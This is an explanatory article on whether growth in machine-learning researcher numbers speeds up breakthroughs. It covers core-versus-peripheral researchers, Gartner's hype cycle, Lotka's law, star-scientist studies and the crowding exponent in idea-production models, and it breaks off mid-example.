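# Core researchers, hype cycles and the pace of breakthroughs in machine learning

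## What are core researchers, hype cycles and frontier progress?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by adjusting themselves to data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Since 2012 it has been the most fashionable part of artificial intelligence, and the number of people working on it has grown many times over. Economists and sociologists of science have long asked what that kind of growth achieves. For machine learning, the question is whether breakthroughs come ten times as fast if ten times as many people work on it.

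Suppose a field with 1,000 researchers and one breakthrough a year grows to 10,000 researchers. Breakthroughs might rise in proportion, to ten a year. In that case, anyone who can forecast the headcount (the number of people in the field, unadjusted for skill, time or equipment) can also forecast progress, and a funder can expect the newest researcher to contribute as much as the average one. Or breakthroughs might rise by less, to three a year, say. Growth would still help, but each new researcher would contribute less than the one before, and a forecaster who assumed that progress grew in proportion to headcount would overestimate it by more and more as the field grew.

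The rate might also stay at one breakthrough a year, if a few people have nearly all the important ideas and would have worked in the field even if it were unfashionable. A forecaster could then ignore headcount, and a funder would do best to find those few people and pay for their time and equipment. In the worst case, the rate falls, for instance to one breakthrough every two years, because good work goes unnoticed among so many papers and the ablest researchers spend their time reviewing and supervising. A funder who wanted discoveries would then pay for fewer people, and a forecaster should expect faster progress once many of the newcomers leave the field.

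A field can pass through more than one of these. The first hundred newcomers may have skills that the field lacked, while the last five thousand mostly add papers for others to review. Hype also brings in money and computers, so even a tenfold rise in breakthroughs would not prove that the newcomers caused it.

### Booms, breakthroughs and the frontier

A boom, or hype period, is a period of years when a field gains attention, money and newcomers much faster than before. A breakthrough is a result that redirects later research. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, redirected computer vision research. The Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, did the same for language research and underlies today's chatbots.

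Frontier progress is improvement in what the best existing systems or theories can do. A laboratory that trains a familiar design on ten times as much data may advance the frontier a long way without redirecting other researchers. An idea can also take years to have an effect. Long short-term memory, a network design from 1997, only became dominant in speech recognition and machine translation in the 2010s. A field can also produce many papers without advancing the frontier or redirecting research.

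### Who belongs to the core

A core researcher is someone whose work changes what others in the field do. A peripheral researcher is also active in the field, but extends, tests or applies other people's ideas. Peripheral work still matters, because someone has to check whether results hold up. Nobody can measure a researcher's influence directly, so people who study the field use proxies, three of which are common.

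The oldest way to identify core researchers is by output, usually together with citations. Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, searched the Scopus database for scientists who had published every year from 1996 to 2011. Of about 15.2 million author identifiers, 150,608 (just under 1%) met this criterion. This group accounted for 41.7% of all papers in the period and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations.

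These startling figures need careful interpretation. Most papers have several authors, and the head of a large laboratory can appear on dozens a year, so a group's share of papers doesn't measure its share of ideas. A famous paper also makes it easier for a scientist to get the grants needed to keep publishing. And the test necessarily excludes newcomers. Someone who entered science in 2000 could not have published in 1996, so the test is a poor way to judge people who arrive in a boom.

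Other studies of "core" scientists require far less than sixteen unbroken years of publishing. One rule, which goes back to the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, sets the minimum number of papers at about three quarters of the square root of the most prolific author's count. *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies* applied this rule to 2,426 publications. The top author had 16 papers, so a researcher needed only three to count as core. Of the 14,660 researchers, 309 (2.1%) qualified, and they produced about 24% of the publications.

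A second approach defines the core by position in the collaboration network, in which each researcher is a dot and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. The core is the dense middle, where people have many co-authors who also work with one another, while people on the periphery have only one or two links to it. One way to find the core is to remove everyone with fewer than, say, five co-authors, then everyone who now has fewer than five left, and repeat until nobody else drops out. Another is to count how often the shortest chain of co-authors between two other researchers runs through a given person. Both methods identify people through whom ideas could travel quickly, but they can't show whether those people came up with the ideas.

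The third criterion, which is more particular to present-day machine learning, is access to frontier compute and to the laboratories that own it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and only a handful of organisations can afford the largest runs. Under this criterion, core researchers are the people who can try an idea at full scale.

A hypothetical researcher, Ana, shows how much the three ways of identifying core researchers can conflict. As a student in 2016, she wrote one paper with two friends, and it now has 12,000 citations. She then joined a company, where she keeps the largest training runs from failing, and has published nothing since. Her citations put her in the core, but the unbroken-publication test that Ioannidis and colleagues used would exclude her. She is at the far edge of the network map because her only links are to those two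 friends, who have both left research. By access to compute, she is among the most central researchers. If she moved to a small university and started writing papers with colleagues around the world, she would move toward the center of the map but lose her access to compute, even though her knowledge hadn't changed.

### The hype cycle

When people talk about a hype curve, they usually mean the one that Gartner, a technology consultancy, first published in 1995. It plots expectations of a technology over time, which Gartner divides into five phases. The first, the "innovation trigger", is a possible breakthrough and some press coverage, often before any usable product exists. Early success stories then raise expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations", though there are also many failures. In the "trough of disillusionment", trials disappoint, interest wanes and some suppliers fail.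 On the "slope of enlightenment", the real uses become clearer and better products appear, and on the "plateau of productivity", mainstream buyers adopt the technology.

*Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) describes the hype cycle as a combination of two curves. The first is the level of hype, which rises sharply and then falls. The second is the maturity of the technology, an S-shaped curve that climbs slowly at first, while people understand little and early investment yields small gains, and then steepens. Together they produce a peak, a dip and a gentler climb. Their interaction should determine the height of the peak and the length of the dip, but the literature has only sketched that relationship.

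Several studies have questioned whether real technologies follow Gartner's hype cycle. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) reviewed Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies, and checked three of them (tidal power, solar cells and power plants that turn coal into gas before burning it) against counts of news articles and search requests. They strongly criticized Gartner's approach and urged the company to base its charts on an explicit mathematical model. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the cycle in Gartner's own technology databases and also found inconsistencies. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) examined internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and concluded that hype patterns vary a lot from one technology to the next.

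*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), by a venture capitalist, looks at what happened to the technologies on two decades of hype cycle charts. Of the technologies on the first chart, object-oriented programming became so common that nobody remarks on it, speech recognition looked nearly ready but needed decades more, and emergent computing disappeared from view. He came to believe that the median technology does not follow the cycle at all, and that people think it does because they remember the technologies that survived.

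The evidence on hype cycles is mixed. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which went through all five phases. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) describes work by Alkemade and Suurs on Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008, which drew on several thousand public statements of expectation and found signs of a hype cycle in all three fuels. Part of the problem is that the curve's vertical axis is not used consistently. Shi and Herniman point out that it sometimes stands for expectation and sometimes for visibility, and a researcher who plots news stories may get a different curve from one who plots patents.

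The safest reading is that surges of attention followed by disappointment are common, and that recovery is not guaranteed. The curve also describes buyers rather than researchers. In discussing its latest AI chart, Gartner (2026) reported that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents and that more than 60% expected to within two years. These figures don't measure how many people do AI research or how often they discover anything.

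AI has been through at least two cycles of boom and bust. Historians differ over the exact years, but they usually date the first boom from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 to around 1974, when funders cut back. The lean period that followed, called an "AI winter", lasted until about 1980. A second boom, in expert systems (programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists), ran from about 1980 to 1987, and a second winter followed, lasting into the mid-1990s. The present boom began with AlexNet in 2012.

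### Shannon's warning

Claude Shannon, one of the four people who proposed the Dartmouth workshop, had founded information theory in 1948 with a paper on the mathematics of sending messages over a channel. By 1955 the field was booming, and its vocabulary had spread so far that the chairman of the engineers' professional group on information theory asked in an editorial whether members should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

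In *The Bandwagon*, Shannon (1956) wrote that information theory had perhaps grown to "an importance beyond its actual accomplishments", partly through its association with fashionable subjects such as computing machines and cybernetics. Scientists in other fields were applying its terms to their own problems, and he warned them that its hard core was a branch of mathematics with a specific purpose. Experiments, for example, would have to establish whether a human being behaves in some situations like an ideal decoder, because no theorem could. He advised his own colleagues to raise their standards and publish a few first-rate papers instead of many half-finished ones.

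Shannon also wrote in his note, "Seldom do more than a few of nature's secrets give way at one time." If so, the number of problems ready to be solved limits the pace of discovery, and adding researchers can't speed it up by much. He also called poor papers a waste of their readers' time, so a crowd that writes them could slow a field down. But he offered no data for either point. He expected many of the theory's ideas to prove useful in other fields, after slow experimental work, and considered some of the early results promising. A founder may also dislike a crowd for reasons that have little to do with the rate of discovery. The note is therefore only weak evidence that this boom was hollow, though it is good evidence that a boom can look hollow to an insider.

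### What can be counted

Papers are the easiest thing to count, but their number is probably the worst guide to breakthroughs. It rises almost automatically with the number of researchers, because students need papers to graduate and academics need them for promotion. It also excludes work that companies don't publish.

Citation counts are a closer measure of influence, but they grow with the field. If 1,000 researchers each write one paper a year with 30 references, they produce 30,000 citations. With 10,000 researchers there are 300,000, and papers can pass a mark such as 1,000 citations without being any better than their predecessors. People also cite a dataset because they used it, or a famous paper out of habit. Psychologists who borrowed the word "entropy" in 1955 and cited Shannon added to his count, whether or not the concept helped their work.

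Benchmark scores, which are systems' results on a fixed set of test problems, measure frontier progress more directly. But once the best systems reach the maximum score, the test can't measure further improvement. Scores can also rise because the test questions leaked into the training data. Real improvement can come from more training compute or from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Only algorithmic progress reveals much about ideas, and a higher score doesn't show which of the two produced it.

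The last of the four measures is expert judgement, which means asking specialists which results redirected the field. It fits the definition of a breakthrough best, but it is also the slowest and most subjective measure. Experts judge with hindsight and tend to remember famous names. They may also disagree on what to count. AlexNet combined decades-old neural networks with a large set of labelled images and graphics chips built for video games, so one historian might call it a breakthrough and another a fortunate combination of three older developments. Because the measures track different things, a boom could increase the number of papers tenfold and raise benchmark scores steeply while the experts' list of breakthroughs grew no faster than before.

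Studies often use the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally researchers contribute. It runs from 0, when everyone contributes the same amount, to 1, when one person contributes everything, though in a small group the maximum is somewhat below 1. It equals the average absolute difference in contribution between two people picked at random, where the same person may be picked twice, divided by twice the mean contribution.

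Suppose five researchers have written 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7 important papers. The mean is 2, and the average difference across all 25 ordered pairs, including each researcher paired with themselves, is 2.56. The Gini coefficient is that difference divided by twice the mean, or 0.64. If a boom then brings in five newcomers who have written no important papers, the mean drops to 1, the average difference drops to 1.64, and the coefficient rises to 0.82, although the original five researchers' output has not changed. A rising Gini coefficient during a boom may therefore mean that the core is producing more, or only that many beginners have arrived, and the underlying counts are needed to tell which.

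## How unequally do researchers contribute to discoveries?

Ioannidis and colleagues found that scientists who published every year had a median of 94 papers over the sixteen years studied, compared with a median of one for everyone else. In 1926, the statistician Alfred Lotka found a simple formula for this kind of gap, and people still start from it when they argue about how much of science a small core produces.

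### How papers divide among authors

Lotka's law holds that the number of authors with n papers falls as 1/n². For every 100 people who write one paper, about 25 write two, 11 write three and one writes ten. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016) re-examined Lotka's data in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*. Lotka had counted the names beginning with A or B in ten years of a chemistry index (6,891 authors) and all the names in a chronicle of outstanding physics up to 1900 (1,325 authors). The best-fitting exponents were 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists, both close enough to 2 for Lotka to call the pattern an inverse square law.

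Suppose 10,000 authors in a field have written one paper each, and nobody has written more than 100. The law then gives 2,500 authors with two papers, about 1,111 with three, and so on down to a single author with 100. If each paper has one author, the totals look like this:

| Papers per author | Authors | Share of authors | Papers | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 61% | 10,000 | 19% |
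| 2 to 9 | 5,398 | 33% | 18,290 | 35% |
| 10 to 100 | 952 | 6% | 23,584 | 45% |

About 6% of authors, those with ten or more papers, write about 45% of the papers. Raising the cap on papers per author from 100 to 1,000 adds only about 90 authors but increases this group's share of the papers to about 62%.

The extremely productive few therefore matter a lot to the total, but Lotka left them out when he fitted his line. He excluded chemists with more than 30 papers and physicists with more than 17, because there were too few of them to give steady counts. That removed about 17% of the chemistry papers and 13% of the physics papers. One of the excluded chemists was Emil Abderhalden, a Swiss biochemist with 346 entries. Lotka noted that there were more such prolific researchers than his law predicted. But he also credited every joint paper to its senior author, so Abderhalden's count partly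 reflects the size of his laboratory.

Price also proposed a rule in 1963 that half the papers in a field come from a group of authors whose size is the square root of the total number. The rule fails in the example above. The square root of 16,350 authors is about 128, but the top 128 write only about 16% of the papers, and it takes the top 1,232 to reach half. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) nevertheless presents the rule as following from Lotka's law. Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, worked out the distribution for which Price's rule would hold exactly, and found no empirical support for it as a model of how much people publish.

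Price's rule also fits artificial intelligence poorly. Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina (2019), in *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications*, counted 23,460 people who wrote AI papers from 2008 to 2017, 81% of whom wrote just one. The square root of 23,460 is about 153, and by their counts the 153 most productive authors received about 5% of all author credits. Even if no two of them ever shared a paper, they worked on at most about 17% of the 9,734 papers.

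Ahmad and colleagues also conclude that AI follows the inverse square law, but their test contradicts this. An exponent of 2 predicts that 61% of authors write a single paper, which is 20 percentage points too low, while an exponent of 2.84 fits well. A higher exponent means fewer prolific authors, so on this evidence, publications looked less concentrated among a few authors in AI than in Lotka's chemistry data.

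Relying on that would be a mistake, however. The team searched one database for the phrase "artificial intelligence", and a neural-network specialist can write fifty papers without using it. Ten years is also a short window, and during a boom many of the researchers counted have only just started publishing. Nicholls (1989), in *Bibliometric modeling processes and the empirical validity of Lotka's Law*, had already complained that tests of the law used such different methods that most of them couldn't be compared. The general pattern (many people with one paper, a few with dozens) appears nearly everywhere, but estimates of the exact exponent are unreliable.

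### The Ortega hypothesis

Counting papers doesn't show whether the same people make the discoveries. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* that experimental science owed much of its progress to astoundingly mediocre men. Sociologists turned this remark into the "Ortega hypothesis", the idea that breakthroughs depend on a large body of modest, little-known work. Ortega would probably have rejected it, since he thought that geniuses build the framework in which ordinary scientists can be useful. The rival "Newton hypothesis" is that great work builds mainly on other great work.

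If Ortega's mediocre men are essential, the researchers who join a field during a boom give the best researchers more to build on. If they aren't, most of these newcomers could leave without affecting work at the frontier.

According to *Newton hypothesis*, a Nintil blog essay on research funding, the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole took the most cited paper of each of 84 physicists and looked up whose work it cited. About 60% of the references went to people in the top nine departments, which employed 21% of physicists. About 70% went to the 26% of physicists who had won at least one award. Less distinguished papers also cited the elite heavily. In *The Ortega Hypothesis*, Cole and Cole (1972) concluded that "a relatively small number of physicists" produce the work on which later discoveries rest.

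The Coles then asked whether physics could shrink without slowing down. They knew that great papers still cited some obscure physicists, but argued that such people are easy to replace. If Murray Gell-Mann, the theorist who proposed quarks, had never worked in physics, his discoveries might have taken much longer, whereas if a physicist whose minor measurement he cited had never entered the field, somebody else would have made it. The Coles did see a danger in cutting the number of doctoral students, because some very bright people might choose another career once physics looked smaller and less attractive.

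These findings assume that reference lists fairly record influence, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts objected that scientists leave out much of what they use. An author may cite one recent paper but not the ten it was built on, so the recent paper gets credit for all eleven. Physicists also seldom cite the generations of builders who improved the instruments and techniques they rely on. Nintil replies that famous methods go uncited too, so a complete record might be even more unequal. That is plausible, but Nintil acknowledges that nobody had tested it.

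In *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) repeated the exercise with some 870,000 papers from 2003 and nearly ten million of their references. In every field, the papers that ended up in the top 1% by citations cited earlier top-1% papers more often than ordinary papers did. To check whether authors were simply copying references everybody already knows, the team looked only at references to work from 2002, which was too new to have become famous, and the pattern barely changed.

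The gap was wide in the life and health sciences and much narrower in the physical sciences, which included computer science. Top papers in the physical sciences relied more on middling work. Bornmann and colleagues concede the main weakness in their argument, which is that nobody knows whether the top papers could have existed without the middling ones they cite. A single citation doesn't show whether the cited work was vital or dispensable.

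Stephen Cole later changed his mind about reducing the number of physicists. In *Little science, big science revisited*, Cole and Meyer (1985) followed new assistant professors at American physics departments between 1963 and 1975, a period when hiring rose sharply and then collapsed. If departments had hired less capable physicists during the boom, a smaller share of those recruits should have produced work that anyone cited, but the share stayed roughly constant. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute rises in direct proportion to the number who enter the field.

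This is the best evidence here for the view that more people means more progress, but it set an extremely low bar of one citation in a physicist's first three years. Even so, 45% of those hired from 1963 to 1965 received no citations in eleven years. If the share of physicists cited at least once stays constant as more are hired, the share as good as Gell-Mann may also stay constant, or the extra recruits may include none.

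### Ability, luck and reputation

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel prize for the transistor, proposed an explanation in 1957 for why researchers' output is so unequal, after studying publication records at laboratories such as Los Alamos. He suggested that writing a good paper takes several abilities, such as finding a problem, working on it effectively and knowing when to stop, and that these abilities multiply. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of eight abilities would then be about 25 times as productive (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6).

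Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, used a similar multiplication to separate a scientist's lasting ability from luck. They started with 2,887 physicists who had published for at least twenty years, and found that each physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Scientists seem to peak young mostly because they write more papers when they are young.

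The simplest explanation would be that every paper is a ticket in the same lottery, and that the people with the biggest hits just bought more tickets. That didn't fit the data. Physicists with a very famous paper also had more citations on their *other* papers than the lottery would predict. So the team gave each scientist a personal multiplier, Q, and wrote the citations that a paper receives in its first ten years as

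citations = Q × p

where p is the luck of that particular project, which everyone draws from the same distribution. A physicist with a Q of 6 who draws a p of 5 gets 30 citations, and one with a Q of 2 needs a p of 15 to match that. Over a long list of papers the luck averages out, so Q can be estimated from the typical citation count of a person's work. It turned out to be fairly stable over a career.

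If Q is a fixed trait, a boom adds more chances at a discovery without raising anyone's Q, so its effect depends on whether the newcomers include people with a high Q. But the model can't show that Q is a trait of the person. A physicist who spends thirty years in a well-funded laboratory with brilliant colleagues could have a stable, high Q because of where she works, and lose it if she moved. The sample also leaves out everyone who quit early, and each author of a joint paper gets full credit for it.

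Fame could also inflate Q. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for well-known scientists getting more credit than unknown ones for the same work. A strong Matthew effect would undermine much of the evidence above, because an elite could dominate citations without having better ideas.

Direct tests find that prestige has a smaller effect on citations than one might expect. Nintil describes a study by Azoulay and colleagues of biologists who won a prestigious long-term appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Winning can't improve a paper already in print, so any jump in its citations should come from prestige alone. Papers from the year before the award gained about three citations, and papers published at least two years before it gained none. The Coles had found something similar for Nobel laureates. In 1961, physicists who would win the prize within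 the next few years received an average of 62 citations, against 42 for those who had recently won it.

Reputation seems to affect funding more than it affects citations. Bol and colleagues studied a Dutch grant scheme for young scientists. Eight years later, the winners had raised about three times as much funding as the losers and were twice as likely to be full professors. Some of the gap arose because the winners were stronger candidates to begin with, but between 10% and 26% of it arose because the losers applied less often afterwards. Some people who never joined the core may have been capable of it but given up.

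### What happens when leading scientists vanish

To learn what would have happened without a particular scientist, we need evidence that citations can't provide, from cases where a scientist died or left the field for reasons unrelated to what was happening in it.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compares the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active with the co-authors of similar scientists who lived. To count as eminent, a scientist needed at least one mark of distinction, such as very large grants, very high citations or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. After the death, the co-authors' output, weighted by journal quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. Output fell most among those who worked on topics close to the eminent scientist's, so the loss probably involved ideas as well as equipment and introductions.

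The co-authors produced 5 to 8% less than they would have otherwise, a real but modest drop.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) then studied whole subfields in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, whose title comes from the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths win because their opponents die. Using a larger set of 452 deaths, they found that after a star died, the star's collaborators published much less in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published over 8% more. These outsiders drew on different literature, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

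The two findings differ because a star makes the people around her more productive but also deters outsiders from entering her field. Few of the stars who died had been in a position to block rivals directly, as journal editors or on grant committees, so outsiders mostly seem to have stayed away by choice, perhaps because they were reluctant to challenge the leading authority on her own subject. After a star's death, outsiders were also slower to enter fields where her collaborators formed a close-knit group or controlled funding and journals.

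The study undermines the idea that only the existing core can lead a field, since capable replacements were available and came in once there was room. It doesn't show that science would be better off with fewer stars. The outsiders were already working scientists, and their new papers may have replaced others they would have written elsewhere, so a subfield can gain from a star's death with no net gain for science as a whole.

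In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, and within about a year German universities had lost roughly 18% of their mathematics professors. Some departments lost more than half their staff and others lost nobody, so the economist Fabian Waldinger could treat the dismissals as a natural experiment and compare the departments.

*Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs published about as much as before, even when they had lost very eminent colleagues in their own department. But *Quality Matters* (2010) found that raising the quality of a mathematics faculty by one standard deviation (a typical difference between departments) made its doctoral students 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors.

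In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared the dismissals with Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, four times the effect of losing 10% of its buildings. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later, partly because they could no longer attract good replacements. Many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad, as the émigré chemists did in the United States, so the world lost less than Germany did.

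Together with the evidence from star deaths, this suggests that a leading researcher's influence runs mainly through co-authors, students and future hires, and that merely sharing a building does little. A young student choosing a thesis topic may need the star in a way that an established colleague does not. This is a problem in a boom, because the number of students can double in a few years while the number of people able to train them well can't.

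### Picking out the core of machine learning in advance

Some machine-learning papers are cited far more than others. A machine-learning paper from Microsoft came first in *Nature*'s 2025 ranking of the most cited papers of this century. It is harder to measure who advances the state of the art. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, examined about 2,000 results on 25 well-known tests. The groups most likely to set a new record spanned several institutions and kept returning to the same test, though returning also gave them more attempts.

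If the core is a fixed set of exceptional people, it should be possible to spot them early. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (Shirouyeh, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2024) follows 9,391 researchers who published their first AI paper between 2006 and 2010, and uses each person's first five years to predict who would rise fastest in the next five. By the end of their first five years, future stars had written an average of 2.82 papers, compared with 1.25 for the others, and had about twice as many citations.

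Their best model scored 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one future star and one other researcher, it would rank the star higher three times out of four. Its usefulness is limited because stars are rare. If 20 of 1,000 newcomers were future stars, a typical test with that score that identified 14 of them would also wrongly flag more than 300 of the others.

Shirouyeh and colleagues also defined stars generously. A researcher qualified by gaining three points in five years on the h-index, which is the largest number h such that the researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Researchers who redirect a field are much rarer, and presumably harder to predict.

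The author lists of landmark papers give a rough idea of how hard it is to identify core researchers in advance. Geoffrey Hinton wrote the 2012 AlexNet paper with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. In 2011, Hinton would have been on anyone's list of core neural-network researchers, after decades of influential work. Sutskever had already written several papers with him, and Krizhevsky had assembled a popular set of small labelled images, but it would have been very hard to pick them out with confidence from the other good students of the time.

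Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal shows a similar mix. In 2014 it produced both the attention mechanism, which lets a translation program focus on the relevant words of a sentence, and generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make realistic images by trying to fool another. Bengio was already eminent, but Dzmitry Bahdanau, first author on the attention paper, was a visiting student, and Ian Goodfellow, first author on the adversarial networks paper, was still working on his doctorate. On the Microsoft paper that topped *Nature*'s ranking, Jian Sun was an established researcher and Kaiming He had won a major conference prize in 2009, while the other two authors were student interns.

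The 2017 Transformer paper fits this pattern least well. Its eight authors stated that they had contributed equally and listed their names in random order. None of them had a standing close to Hinton's. Noam Shazeer had been a respected engineer at Google since 2000, Łukasz Kaiser had trained as a logician, and Aidan Gomez was an undergraduate intern. Probably none of the eight was among the field's most cited people at the end of 2016. They all had access to Google's computers, but so did thousands of their colleagues.

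These few papers were chosen because they turned out to matter, so they provide only limited evidence. They suggest that promising laboratories were easier to identify than promising individuals. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because famous laboratories attract many ambitious students, and most of those students never write anything comparable to AlexNet.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who wrote the AlexNet paper, would clearly have been in the field anyway, because all three chose neural networks when most computer scientists regarded them as a dead end. Kaiser moved into deep learning from another subject after 2012, and Gomez was still at school when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest.

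## What should doubling the number of researchers do?

Newcomers such as Kaiser and Gomez show that a boom can bring in people who matter, but two names can't tell anyone how many extra breakthroughs to expect when a field doubles in size. Economists who study growth have a standard formula for this, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

rate of new ideas = δ · L^λ · A^φ

L is the headcount, and A is the field's existing stock of ideas. The crowding exponent, λ, sets how strongly the rate responds to L, and φ sets how strongly it responds to A. The constant δ converts the result into ideas per year and accounts for anything else that affects the rate, such as equipment quality.

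If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of new ideas. If λ is 0.5, the rate grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so doubling them multiplies the rate by only 1.41, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 3.2.

| λ | Rate after headcount doubles | Rate after headcount rises tenfold | Growth in headcount needed to double the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 2 times |
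| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 5.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 1.6 times | 32 times |

The other exponent, φ, would matter even if headcount never changed. Old ideas can make new ones easier to find, as the attention mechanism did for the Transformer. But each discovery also leaves one fewer easy discovery for the next person. φ is positive if the first effect is stronger and negative if the second is.

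Suppose a field has 100 ideas and finds ten more a year, with λ at 0.5 and φ at −0.5. If its number of researchers doubles, the rate jumps to about 14 a year. Ideas become harder to find as the stock grows, and the rate falls back to ten a year once the field has 200 ideas, between eight and nine years later. Without the doubling, the rate would have fallen to about 7.6 a year by then.

Both exponents can make output per researcher fall during a boom, so they are easy to confuse. Their effects would differ in a bust, because crowding would ease at once if the newcomers left, but the easy ideas would already have been found.

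### Why the newcomers might add less

One reason λ could be below 1 is that researchers duplicate each other's work. Suppose 100 questions are ready to be answered and each researcher picks one at random. A hundred researchers will cover about 63 of the questions, because many will pick a question that someone else has also picked. Two hundred will cover about 87, which is only 1.37 times as many and corresponds to a λ of about 0.45. Real researchers can do better than this by talking to each other, or do worse by all chasing the same fashionable question. Some duplication is also useful, because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes.

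Another reason is that the recruits may be weaker. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, tried to measure this for American research as a whole by inferring ability from pay. People who moved from research into other graduate jobs earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that those on the edge of a research career are less able than the average researcher. Using a model that combined this with the widening spread of pay, they estimated that researchers' average ability fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the workforce in research tripled.

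Their explanation doesn't fully apply to a boom in a single field. Most of the decline came from the expansion of college education, and the share of graduates who became researchers fell. A fashionable field can recruit people from other sciences as well as people who would otherwise have done no research, and its recruits from physics may be as good as anyone already in the field.

Finally, people who work together have to coordinate. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This became known as Brooks's law. The people who understand the project have to spend time training new staff, someone has to divide the work again, and there are more people to keep informed. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, and a team of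 twenty has 190.

If Brooks was right, λ is negative for a while after a hiring spree. His law, which he called an outrageous oversimplification, was about a single project with a deadline. It probably applies best to a group training one large model together, and much less to a whole field, where laboratories on different continents can work for years without coordinating.

### Estimates of the crowding exponent

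Published estimates of λ disagree too much to be of much use for forecasting. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled estimates from many studies and found an average of around 0.2. At that value, a tenfold rise in headcount would raise the rate of new ideas by less than 60%. They also found some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research input by labor, which is closer to headcount, and lower in studies that covered only rich countries.

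Other economists assume much higher values. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a well-known study of research productivity, sets λ at 1 for its main results and then checks them with 0.75. It reports no consensus on the right value, and notes that the economist Michael Kremer even considered one above 1, because people in a larger network have more colleagues to learn from.

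They also expected crowding to be worse when research grows suddenly than when it grows gradually. A field that doubles in two years has less time to train people and open up new questions than one that doubles in thirty, so a λ estimated from decades of slow growth may be too high for a boom.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also use a λ of 0.75 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* to forecast how a huge supply of artificial researchers would affect technological progress. They calculate that 100 times as much research effort in a year would speed up progress about 30 times. They took the value from the check by Bloom and colleagues, who had assumed it without estimating it. As support, they cite work by Jones and Williams suggesting that λ is above 0.5. They also argue that λ would be closer to 1 for AI researchers, because part of the apparent crowding effect comes from additional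 recruits being less able, whereas copies of a program are all equally able.

The disagreement arises partly because λ is hard to separate from φ. Headcount and the stock of ideas usually grow together, so economists can attribute a fall in ideas per researcher to either exponent. For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues' results imply a φ of about −2.1 if λ is 1, but about −1.4 if λ is 0.75. Neves and Sequeira (2018) concluded in a companion meta-analysis, *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, that φ is high, though below 1. The estimates differ even on whether existing ideas help or hinder new ones, which is a reason to be wary of any forecast that depends on the exact exponents.

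### If the ablest were already in the field

The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, but the last section gave plenty of evidence that they aren't. A more pessimistic argument about booms is therefore that the people with the best ideas tend to care about a subject before it is fashionable, so most of them are already in the field when the boom begins, and the boom mostly adds people with weaker ideas.

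The blogger Scott Alexander heard a strong version of this argument at a conference about Bloom and colleagues' paper. On this view, the best researchers would be hard to keep out of their field, and everyone who joins later is a competent careerist. Five geniuses would then make as much progress alongside half a million careerists as alongside five.

A less extreme example, with illustrative numbers, shows what the argument depends on. A field has 1,000 researchers who produce 1,000 units of useful work a year, and 100 core researchers produce half of it. That is five units per core researcher and about 0.56 for each of the other 900. A boom then brings in 1,000 newcomers, 2% of whom are as good as the existing core.

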